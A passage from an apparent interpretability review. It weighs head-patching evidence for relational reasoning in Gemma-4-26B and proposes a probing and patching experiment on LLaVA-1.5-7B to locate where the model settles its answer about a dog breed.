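Patching single heads in Gemma-4-26B gave a similar order. The strongest effect in favour of the object match came from a head in layer 12, and the strongest in favour of the relational match came from one in layer 28. In five further models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network. Patching also narrowed the late stage to a few heads.

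It is less clear that these heads represent the relation. Minegishi and colleagues patched between two versions of a trial in which the relational match was labelled "A" or "B". This test would also pick out a head that merely carried the chosen letter to the output. When they switched off the three strongest relational heads, the model's direct answers fell to chance. If an object circuit had been competing with the relational one, the model might have started choosing the object match and scored well below chance. But switching off the same heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles whose answers are not a choice between two letters, more than switching off random heads did. Patching between trials with the same letter but different choices would help separate the two explanations.

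The intervention also showed that the three heads matter for Gemma-4-26B's direct answers but are not its only way to reach the relational match. With the heads switched off, the model still chose that match every time if it could write out its reasoning first. The similarity scores could not have revealed this limit on the heads' role.

### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

Neither study predicted which layer an intervention should affect. *How Vision Becomes Language* came closer by using its layer-by-layer measurements to predict that, if the question's tokens could not attend to the image in any layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, more of the predictive information in the final layer should be unique to the image. This prediction specifies the direction of the change but not its depth, although claims about stages concern depth.

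A decisive experiment would use LLaVA-1.5-7B and photographs of about ten dog breeds that the model can identify reliably. The anchor prompt would be "Does this image show a beagle?", with a yes-or-no answer, so that the answer depends on the breed. Three variants, one for each of Yu and Lee's three kinds of prompt change, would replace "show" with "feature", "beagle" with "husky", and "yes or no" with "1 or 0".

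The researchers would store the hidden states of the image tokens, the question's tokens, the template markers and the last token, and train new probes for breed on each group for each prompt. When the question is about beagles, the answer is "no" for nine of the ten breeds, so a probe that tells those nine apart must be reading the breed, not the answer. A separate probe for the answer would need training on the beagle and husky questions together.

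They would then patch the same states between pictures of different breeds, keeping the prompt fixed. With 200 pairs, four token groups, 32 layers and four prompts, this takes 102,400 patched runs, which is feasible because each run produces only one word.

One more intervention would address the early layers by replacing the last token's state after layer 4 with its average over all photographs under the same prompt. This would remove information about the breed from the last token but keep information about the wording. The three explanations predict different results for this intervention.

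| Explanation | New breed probes on the last token, layers 1–4 | Answer after averaging the last token at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the early visual information | Better than the controls | Correct answer becomes less likely |
| The information is there but the model does not need it | Better than the controls | No change |
| The early signal is too weak to mean anything | No better than the controls | No change |

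Researchers would also need to define the later boundaries before running the patches. They could define the layer at which the last token takes over as the first layer where patching it produces at least half the effect of swapping the pictures. On Yu and Lee's account, this should happen between layers 12 and 15, and at nearly the same layer whether the model answers "yes" or "1". If the text-mediated account is right, the question's tokens should lose influence as the last token gains it. If the direct account is right, the image tokens should lose influence instead. If the last token took over only at layer 20, the published boundaries would be wrong about where the model settles its answer, even if every probe curve matched those Yu and Lee reported.
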